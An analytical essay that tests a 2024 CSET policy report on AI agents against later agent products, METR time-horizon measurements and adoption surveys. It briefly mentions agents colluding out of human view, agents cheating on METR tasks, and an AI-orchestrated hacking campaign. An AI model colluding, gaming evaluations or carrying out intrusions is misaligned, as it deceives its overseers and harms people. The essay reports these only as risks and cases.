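# CSET's October 2024 report on AI agents, checked against the agents and policies of 2025

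## The October 2024 report and the expectations that can be checked

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions itself. Asked about booking a flight, for example, an agent can open the airline's website and book it, while a chatbot can explain how. Researchers have built simple agents for decades, mostly for closed settings such as board games. In 2023, developers began building them on large language models (LLMs), the models trained on large amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) set out for policymakers what such agents could do, where the technology might go, and which laws and safeguards might limit the harm. Its expectations can now be compared with the products and policies that followed.

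The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, published the report. CSET says it was founded in early 2019 and that its purpose is to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and what they mean for national and international security. In May 2024 it held a workshop on agents for people from industry, academia, government and civil society, and in October it published the results under the names of 18 participants. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, is listed first. The five workshop organisers come before the other participants, who are listed alphabetically by first name, so the order doesn't show who wrote what.

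The authors' backgrounds partly explain the report's contents. Only Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind is affiliated with a company that develops LLMs. Kathleen Fisher ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Chris Painter was head of policy at METR, a group that evaluates AI models. At least five of the others work on law. The discussion of liability and legal doctrine runs to about five pages, while the part on how agents will develop and spread takes about two, most of it under headings phrased as questions. In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Toner called the publication a "first-of-its-kind look" at sophisticated agents. That is a little generous, since the report itself cites earlier and more extensive catalogues of agents' benefits and harms, including one from OpenAI and one by Gabriel and others.

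### From language model to agent

An LLM on its own produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The user supplies a goal, such as creating a pitch deck for a new company and sending it to five suitable investors. The scaffolding puts that goal into a prompt, along with instructions for operating the tools, and feeds the prompt to the model. The model replies with text, which the scaffolding converts into a command that a browser or another program can execute. The scaffolding then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, an agent likewise acts on an environment and receives the environment's new state in return.

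Nobody designed LLMs to be the basis for agents, and Toner and colleagues noted that developers seldom explained why they were building on them. They guessed that LLMs already had, to some degree, several abilities that an agent needs. The models hold a good deal of knowledge about the world, follow instructions in ordinary language and can draft plans for open-ended goals. They also work natively with the tools people use to do business on a computer, such as email and web pages.

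People disagree about where a chatbot ends and an agent begins, and the workshop participants did not try to settle the question. The report proposes four properties that a system can have to varying degrees. The more it has of them, the more "agentic" it is.

| Property | Less agentic | More agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | Carries out single, explicitly defined tasks | Pursues complex, longer-term goals, or several different ones |
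| Environment complexity | Works only in simple, predictable settings | Works in open-ended settings with many possible states and actions |
| Independent planning and adaptation | Follows steps that someone laid down in advance | Makes its own plan and changes it as circumstances change |
| Direct action | Gives a human information or advice to act on | Acts in its environment itself, whether real or virtual |

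Computer intrusion illustrates the scale. A chatbot that suggests tactics or writes snippets of code for a hacker scores low on direct action, because nothing happens until the human uses the advice. A system that plans and acts alone to win a "Capture the Flag" contest, a staged hacking competition, is more agentic. But its goal and surroundings are simpler than in a real intrusion, and its actions have no effect outside the contest. A system that plans and carries out a real intrusion from one high-level instruction scores high on all four properties. Advisory chatbots already existed in 2024. By the end of 2025, the high end of the scale had begun to look less hypothetical. CSET refers to Chinese hackers' use of Anthropic's tools that year in the first reported AI-orchestrated hacking campaign.

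The properties can also vary independently. A personal assistant that books appointments through a few dedicated software channels works in a fairly simple environment. With a browser and access to the open internet, the same assistant works in a far more complex environment, although its goal has not changed.

Counting agents requires a cut-off, which a graded scale does not provide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, set one. It required autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with an environment, and generality, and defined some of these concretely. For example, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls in a row without help, and to change things on a computer rather than only read them. These criteria closely resemble the 2024 list but do not independently confirm it, because both publications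 drew on work by Gabriel and by Alan Chan, who attended the CSET workshop.

### Agents as the workshop found them

The interest that led to the workshop began in 2023 with small open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which wrapped software around an LLM so that it would pursue a goal instead of holding a conversation. These projects made errors too often to be of much practical use. Toner and colleagues inferred from them that the gap between generating text and taking actions might be much smaller than people had assumed.

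Large companies had reached a similar view by May 2024. At its developer conference that month, Microsoft promised AI tools that would act as independent agents with less human intervention. At its own conference, Google previewed an agent that could return a pair of shoes by finding the receipt in the user's email, filling in the return form and scheduling a pickup. Start-ups such as Adept, MultiOn and Lindy had raised hundreds of millions of dollars on similar promises. The tasks in the promotional videos were modest, such as adding a sales lead to a customer database or ordering a burger.

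The workshop participants asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a specific branch of the Washington, D.C. library, and it got both the book and the branch wrong. In earlier trials, it had once reserved the correct book at the wrong branch and once got both right. The authors did not name the agent, and a few attempts at one task are too few to establish a failure rate. The test still illustrates their argument that a chance of failure at each step makes long tasks much less likely to succeed than short ones. They concluded that agents were "not particularly useful today" and that widespread adoption was unlikely without further advances.

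### What kind of statement can be checked

The authors attached no probabilities and very few dates to their expectations, so a fair check has to begin by separating what they observed, what they expected and what they feared.

The report's descriptions of agents in 2024 are the easiest to deal with. Only evidence from that year can show whether agents often got stuck on simple errands. An agent that reserves library books flawlessly in 2026 doesn't show that the report was wrong about the one its authors tried. The descriptions are useful here mainly as a baseline for measuring later change.

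The report also contains directional expectations about which uses of agents would come first, how the market would form, and what would shape the standards by which agents identify themselves. These expectations don't specify how fast the changes would happen. Checking one means comparing the order or pattern of events with what the report expected, and weighing the result by how firmly the expectation was stated, which varied a good deal. The report says "we should expect" higher adoption in software fields, but only that companies "may" prefer to begin where regulation is light. It lists several possible market structures without choosing one, so no outcome could have refuted it on that point, and a reader can only check which possibility came about.

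The conditional warnings are the hardest to judge. Most describe harms that may follow if highly capable agents come into widespread use. People who hand a task to an agent may lose the skill to do it, and then depend on the agent and the company behind it. Agents that communicate in ways humans cannot easily observe could collude, as simple pricing programs already do. Agents used as personal assistants would probably store data at least as private as a search history, and hackers, police with a warrant or data buyers might obtain that data. Cheap agent labour could displace workers by taking over many tasks of low to medium complexity, and could make both scientific experiments and scams easier to run at scale.

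If the condition is not met, the absence of these harms is not evidence either way. It is hard to say whether it has been met, because the report sets no threshold for "highly capable" or "widespread". Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. "At least experimenting" includes a company with a single trial project, and Staufer and colleagues caution that conflicts of interest and hype can bias such figures. It would be hard to call this widespread use of highly capable agents. Even if the condition were met, some of the harms would be slow to appear or hard to see. Skills fade over years, successful collusion is hidden almost by definition, and job losses have many causes besides AI.

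A single early case, such as an agent leaking a user's private messages, still shows that the mechanism the report describes is real, though not how common the harm will be. The expectations about accidents and misuse are easier to test than the rest. The executive summary ties these dangers to agents' ability to pursue complex goals without human intervention and doesn't mention widespread use, while the conclusion makes them depend on widespread use, like the report's other expectations. Under the summary's wording, incidents from 2025 are directly relevant.

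The report's conclusion said it was hard to tell whether agents would progress and spread rapidly or remain "primarily research curiosities" over the coming years, and it advised policymakers to prepare for a wide range of outcomes. The report therefore did not predict the rush of agent products in 2025, and it cannot be faulted for failing to date it. It did say that, given the money and effort going into agents, AI systems should increasingly move out of games and chat windows and into the real world, but it did not commit to a pace.

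### Evidence from the authors' own circle

Some of the later evidence comes from people who helped to write the report. Two of them now hold more senior posts at their organisations, Helen Toner as executive director of CSET and Chris Painter as president of METR, according to their staff pages (CSET, *Helen Toner*; METR, *Chris Painter*). METR's measurements are among the main evidence on how capable agents have become. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is one of the 2025 AI Agent Index's two senior authors. Others moved into policy. Thomas Woodside, one of the workshop's organisers, co-founded the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored California's AI transparency bill, SB 53. In a press release from Encode, an advocacy group, he praised the bill for the visibility it would give into developers' safety practices. Krystal Jackson co-wrote risk-management standards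 for agents that the University of California, Berkeley published in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

The overlap is less of a problem for METR's figures, because the 2024 report made no forecast of speed for them to confirm. The Index needs more care because it records how little developers disclose about safety, and Kolt had already put his name to a report arguing that the world needed better ways to see what agents were doing. But Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, archived the web pages they used and gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

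### The expectations

The list below gives each expectation, how firmly the authors held it, and what would have counted against it.

1. Better LLMs, scaffolding and training will make agents more capable. The authors made this depend on existing trends continuing and noted that views differed. Stronger models without better agents would have told against it.
2. AI systems will increasingly act in the real world, outside games and chat windows. They said "we should expect" this. Agents that never got beyond demonstrations would have refuted it.
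3. Software engineering, cybersecurity and customer support will adopt agents at higher rates than other fields. This was equally firm, and would fail if other fields took the lead.
4. Agents for specific uses may spread before general-purpose ones. This was tentative, and early mass use of general assistants would count against it.
5. Companies may begin in lightly regulated settings, and agents for major industries may come early. This was tentative too. Early leadership by health care or finance would weigh against the part about regulation.
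6. A few LLM companies may sell their own agents, other firms may build agents on those companies' models, or free open-source agents may prevail. The authors did not choose between these, so the only question is which came about.
7. Without regulation, the services that agents need to access will shape how agents identify themselves. They called this likely. Standards that took shape without regard to those services' requirements would count against it.
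8. Courts will apply existing law to harm that agents cause, and common industry practice will influence what counts as negligence. They were firm that existing law would play a part and left the details open. Courts that found existing doctrines unusable would contradict it.
9. Widespread use of highly capable agents may bring skill fade, collusion, loss of privacy and disruption of work. Only widespread use without these harms could refute the warning, so for now early cases can support it but their absence cannot disprove it.

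## Agent capabilities: from a failed library booking to tasks of several hours

Toner and colleagues attribute the unreliability of agents in 2024 to compounding errors. If an agent completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, so an agent that gets nearly every click right can still fail in most attempts to reserve a library book. For a 100-step task, the success rate is 37% at 99% per step and 90% at 99.9%.

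If p is the success rate per step, the length at which an agent's success on the whole task falls to 50% is ln 0.5 / ln p, or 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting errors to a tenth therefore allows tasks about ten times as long, and a difference of less than one percentage point per step can separate a demonstration from a usable product. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the group's first large set of tests, similarly reported that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single one.

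The formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but agents can recover from many mistakes, for example by going back after opening the wrong page. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. Steps also aren't independent. An agent that misreads the request at the start may do everything afterwards competently and still deliver the wrong book.

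### How METR measures a time horizon

Counting steps is awkward because a step has no agreed definition. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. For each agent, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success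 falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones.

The result measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also for someone new to the project. A new hire or freelancer could finish a two-hour task in two hours, but a colleague who knew the code might need much less.

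*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results in early 2025, reached 59 minutes. Linear interpolation between the two on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 20 minutes for May 2024, when the CSET workshop met. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 at 2 hours 17 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart that December, METR (2026) gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

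The leading time horizon grew about fivefold within 2025. Over 2019–2025 as a whole, it doubled about every seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024.

Time horizons grew faster in 2026 than at least one informed forecaster expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

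On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which drew on reporting by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate.

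### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's data can be used to test the argument about multiplying errors. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

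This predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. It also predicts that an agent would achieve 99% success only on tasks one-seventieth as long as its 50% horizon, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet means under a minute. Someone who wants an assistant to book flights presumably cares more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

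Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task, and found that the risk fell for every model. Ord accepted this result but warned that, although Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

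The apparent fall in risk may come from averaging over easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance, average success over 20 steps is 67%. A single constant risk would then imply 45% over 40 steps, but the average is 54%, because by then most of the remaining successes come from the easy tasks. The risk seems to fall with length although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted can't rule out a risk that rises within each task. Using repeated runs of the same task, which carry more information, Zhao found no evidence of a falling risk for any model, and some evidence against it for five leading ones, under assumptions that the data can't verify.

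Repeated runs of the same task also end the same way more often than they would if failures were independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if runs were independent. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore depends on which tasks it gets, and trying again won't help with a task it can't do. Toner and colleagues were right that longer tasks fail more often, but their explanation accounts for only part of the pattern.

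### What the critics leave standing

METR's estimates for long tasks are based on few examples. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train for, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

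The human completion times are also uncertain, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how this uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the doubling time.

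Nguyen and Fithian pointed out that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the curve overstates how much the models improved in that period. The growth during 2025, from one hour to nearly five, was above that range. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated the models' ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results almost matched METR's chart.

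These problems don't overturn the finding that software ability has risen steeply, but they do rule out giving an exact horizon for a particular model, and figures for high reliability are even less certain. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between equally long tasks changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The rise is still enough to confirm the 2024 report's first expectation, that agents would become more capable.

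### Browsers, messy projects and judgment

The library booking was a browser task, however, and METR's main suite consists mostly of software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) also estimates horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks in which an agent works a computer or websites through the screen. These horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than the horizons of around 100 minutes for software and reasoning. They were therefore 1 to 2.5 minutes, about as long as a person needs to reserve a book online. More than a year after the workshop, the leading models still had roughly even odds of completing computer tasks of that length.

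Computer use was improving at a similar rate. A 40- to 100-fold gap is five to seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, browser agents were about two years behind coding agents. If they kept that pace, their horizon would have reached 16 to 40 minutes by November 2026. This extrapolation suggests why an agent that can do hours of programming may still be a mediocre personal assistant.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and aims that nobody has fully written down. Kwa and colleagues found agents much weaker on "messier" tasks. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

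Companies' own records also suggest that benchmark horizons overstate the length of tasks AI can handle at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their work with METR horizons inferred from the models' scores on a general capability index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because Naam used inferred horizons rather than METR's direct measurements, the extrapolation may account for part of the gap. Still, the gap is too large to ignore when converting benchmark results into weeks of a researcher's labour.

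METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. The first test depends on the standards of one employer in a specialised field, but it is close to what a company would want from a senior employee. The same generation of models can nonetheless complete a week of well-specified programming.

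### Why software came first

Helen Toner had described the likely cause in April 2025. *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* explained how companies train "reasoning models", which work through a problem in text before answering. In this training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and becomes more likely to repeat the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. Someone or something has to grade every attempt. A program that runs tests on code or checks a proof is faster than a human grader and costs almost nothing, so a company can scale up the training for as long as it has computing power.

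Toner distinguished tasks that are easy to check from tasks with a definite answer. Many different poems can satisfy a list of formal constraints, and it is easy to check whether one does. Whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory, so that question is much harder to train on.

She asked how many other fields would allow automatic grading, and how much the gains would carry over to fields that don't. Companies were already using one LLM to grade another's work, which is flexible but may reward the wrong thing. She also pointed out that models trained on mathematics and code had learned to notice a mistake, go back and try again. That habit is useful in almost any field, and it weakens the argument that errors multiply with each step of a task, because an agent can correct some of them along the way.

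If many people used agents, each user could mark a task as done or botched, and developers could train the next version on those marks. But this required an agent already useful enough for people to use heavily, "a threshold today's agents do not seem to have crossed". A month earlier, METR had written that the best agents couldn't reliably handle even remote executive assistance. Both judgments were close to what Toner and colleagues had concluded about the agents of 2024, although agents' time horizon on software tasks had since reached an hour.

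Besides better models, scaffolding and training, the 2024 report listed new methods for improving LLMs' reasoning and agents built from scratch without an LLM as possible routes to better agents. It attributed recent gains mainly to the underlying models and did not rank the routes. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, between the workshop and the report's publication, and by the following April Toner considered such models central to recent progress. Workshop participants had already seen why this would favour some fields, noting that agents are easier to train where developers can quickly tell good performance from bad, as in software engineering. In her post, Toner also asked what happens in other fields.

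She guessed that automatic grading would spread to some further fields, and that the resulting models would then need only small, hand-made sets of examples to do excellent work in many more. METR's judgment tasks suggest that the second prediction had not fully come true by late 2026. Heavier reinforcement learning also did not bring a sudden leap in 2025. Greenblatt had thought it might, which made an eight-hour horizon by August seem plausible to him, but he instead saw progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

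### Was progress hard to measure?

Toner and colleagues called the ability to assess agents' capabilities and real-world effects "very limited". They complained that most evaluations looked only at a model's output, although an agent's behaviour depends on the environment it acts in. Within five months, METR had published a scale that let people compare a 2019 model with a 2025 one and track the trend, so by spring 2025 the complaint was out of date for well-specified software tasks.

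Agents outgrew METR's task suite faster than METR could extend it, and the full title of its November 2026 update ends with "and are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time, because someone has to pay an expert for every attempt. An evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and some prominent models in 2026 went without a published figure.

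The CSET report also called for test environments in which agents interact with other systems, and warned that without them people would discover many of the risks only in real use. METR's tasks involve no interaction with other agents. In this respect, the report's description of 2024 still applied at the end of 2025, when millions of people could already send an agent onto the open web.

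## Deployment: which uses came first, how fast, and who sells agents

Between October 2024 and October 2025, AI companies went from demonstrating agents to selling them. This matches the 2024 report's expectation that AI systems would increasingly act outside games and chat windows. It is less clear how much people used these products and what they used them for.

### The products

The sequence of releases began in October 2024, the month CSET published its report. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented a test version of Claude that operates a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic offered it only to software developers and warned that it was cumbersome and error-prone. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, or 22.0% when allowed more steps.

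| Launch | Product | What it does | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Operates a computer through the screen | Developers |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Works websites in its own browser | US subscribers to the Pro plan |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Reads, edits and tests software code | Developers, in a limited preview |
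| March 2025 | Manus | Carries out general tasks from a chat window | Invited users |
| 9 July 2025 | Comet (Perplexity) | Browser with a built-in assistant | $200-a-month subscribers and some people on a waiting list |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Combines Operator with research tools and a virtual computer | Paying subscribers |
| 21 October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Browser with ChatGPT built in | Mac users, with agent mode for paying ones |

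Price, geography and quotas kept most people away from browser agents for much of 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) limited the company's first browser agent to one plan in one country. Perplexity launched Comet for subscribers to its $200 Max plan, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity launches Comet AI browser for $200 Max subscribers* (2025), and made it generally available on desktop only in October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) set a limit of 400 messages a month for Pro subscribers and 40 for other paying users. Forty messages a month is little more than one a day, so most subscribers couldn't use the agent for daily errands without buying extra credits. Business and university plans got the agent on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's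 *ChatGPT agent* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) promised versions for Windows and phones, but OpenAI closed the browser without releasing it beyond the Mac, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*.

OpenAI found that many of the requests users gave Operator were better suited to its deep research tool, which means that those users wanted an answer rather than an action. Operator's launch demonstration covered dinner reservations, tickets and groceries, which are all easy to arrange without an agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025). The user also had to stay nearby to enter passwords and watch for mistakes, so the agent saved little time on short errands.

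The case for coding agents was stronger. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reported that, in early tests, the tool finished in one pass some tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic sells the tool and chose these examples, which were presumably among the best results. But a programmer who saves 45 minutes still saves time after spending ten minutes checking the work. Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, recorded Claude Code's release on 24 February as a preview for a limited number of developers.

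### How many companies used agents

McKinsey's mid-2025 survey gives the clearest picture of business use. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of respondents' organisations were "at least experimenting" with agents, with 39% experimenting and 23% scaling an agent. "Scaling" means expanding an agent's use within at least one business function, such as IT or marketing. Most of the 23% were scaling agents in only one or two functions, and no more than 10% of respondents' organisations were doing so in any single function.

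McKinsey repeated the survey in May and June 2026 with 1,719 respondents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% among those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and from 21% to 22% among smaller ones. Weighting the two groups by number of respondents gives about 29% overall in 2026.

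The share of organisations with no agents also hardly changed, falling from 30% to 27% among large organisations and from 42% to 41% among smaller ones. Most of the year's growth therefore came from large companies that had already been trying agents out.

These figures are mostly managers' impressions. Of the 1,490 respondents in 2026 who used AI in their own jobs, 1,078 were executives or senior managers, who may know more about what their company has bought than about what their staff use. McKinsey also has a commercial interest, because it advises companies on adopting AI. Neither problem explains why large and small organisations diverged, since both answered the same questions.

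### Software first, customer support less clearly

Toner and colleagues expected higher adoption in software engineering, cybersecurity and customer support than elsewhere. Among technology companies, 24% were scaling agents in software engineering, the highest figure for any function in any industry, and 22% in IT, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. Across all industries, respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey most often reported agents in IT and knowledge management. Technology companies are a fairer test of the software engineering prediction, because the overall shares include respondents whose companies write little software.

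By mid-2026, software engineering had joined IT and knowledge management as one of the three leading functions for agent use across all industries. About two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, and at large companies the share was 31%. Coding agents had spread about as widely as all other kinds of AI agent combined. The workshop participants had expected this because a computer can check code automatically, and that reason also held up.

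The evidence on customer support is mixed. In media and telecommunications, 16% of respondents were scaling agents in service operations in 2025, which was high for that survey. Respondents also named contact-centre automation among the most common uses of AI, but that includes ordinary chatbots. Toner and colleagues had in mind an agent that can change a customer's account, rather than a chatbot that gives advice or passes the customer to a human. Service operations were not among the three leading functions in either year.

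One of the main uses in IT, however, was the service desk, which is customer support for a company's own staff. An employee with a locked account can tell within minutes whether the agent has fixed it. Toner and colleagues had picked out customer support because it gives such quick feedback, and that reasoning held up better here than the example itself.

Cybersecurity is harder to judge because McKinsey does not list it as a separate function. In the best-known early case, the 2025 hacking campaign, attackers used Anthropic's tools. The campaign shows that agents can do such work, but it is weak evidence of how many security teams had adopted them.

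### Narrow agents and general ones

The report suggested that agents built for specific uses might be the first to be widely adopted, because general ones were still too unreliable. This would be wrong if judged only by release dates, since two general-purpose agents, Anthropic's computer use and OpenAI's Operator, came out before the coding agent Claude Code.

The order of adoption fits the report better. General agents were on sale in 2025, but they did ordinary office work unevenly. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT agent's slideshows could look rudimentary, and the agent scored 45.5% on a test of editing real spreadsheets, compared with 71.3% for people. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, experts rated the agent's output as good as or better than a human's in roughly half of cases, so a manager who can't tell in advance which tasks it will do well has to check all of its work.

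Coding agents also make the distinction between narrow and general agents less useful than it looked in 2024. Staufer and colleagues excluded agents that only write code from their Index but included Claude Code, because it can do general tasks by writing programs. Someone who wants to rename a thousand files or compile a table from public data can ask a coding agent to do it and never read the code. The expectation about which agents would spread first was right, but one of the specialised products was already becoming general-purpose.

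OpenAI's later decisions support the same conclusion. The company scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI moved the browser's agent functions into a new ChatGPT desktop app and was cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. The separate browser lasted less than ten months, and browsing became one tool of a general work agent.

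### Regulated industries, less regulated tasks

The report also suggested that companies might begin where regulation is light, because deploying agents there would presumably cost less. Technology companies did lead in 2025, followed by media and telecommunications. Health care came third, ahead of many less regulated industries. McKinsey's chart lists these three first and banks and retailers last. If that order is a ranking, the bottom two include both a heavily regulated industry, banking, and a more lightly regulated one, retail.

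Within health care, however, agents were most common in knowledge management, where 14% of respondents were scaling them, and in IT. Insurance, another closely regulated industry, led all others in using agents for marketing and sales. None of these uses requires an agent to treat a patient or decide a claim. Companies in regulated industries seem to have started with their less regulated tasks, so the expectation fits tasks better than it fits industries.

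The health care figures come from only 129 respondents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 14% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. In 2026 McKinsey no longer named health care among the leaders, but it had only 52 health care respondents that year, so the change may be due to chance.

Developers set similar limits themselves. OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions and decisions on job applications, and ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers. Atlas paused on financial sites unless the user was watching. ChatGPT agent was unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland at launch, and OpenAI did not say why. These limits probably have as much to do with the harm a mistake could cause as with the law, and the report did not distinguish between these reasons.

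The other half of the expectation, that agents for major industries might come early, is too vague to test well. Health care and software, both major industries, count in its favour.

### Who sells agents

Two of the market structures that Toner and colleagues described came about together. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own agents, and they also sell their models to other companies that build agents. When Anthropic introduced computer use, the companies trying it included two developers of coding agents, Replit and Cognition, and Replit was using it in its own agent. Few companies supply the models that agents run on. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

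Model companies that also sell agents compete with their own customers. Anthropic launched Claude Code in an announcement that also quoted Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, praising Anthropic's new model. Such a supplier sets its rival's largest cost and can keep improvements for its own product. A two-tier market may therefore be more concentrated than the number of agent sellers suggests.

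In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, drew a lot of attention. The software is free, but it needs a model, and many users connect it to a commercial one. This differs from the report's open-source scenario, in which the leading LLM companies would lose their advantage over free alternatives.

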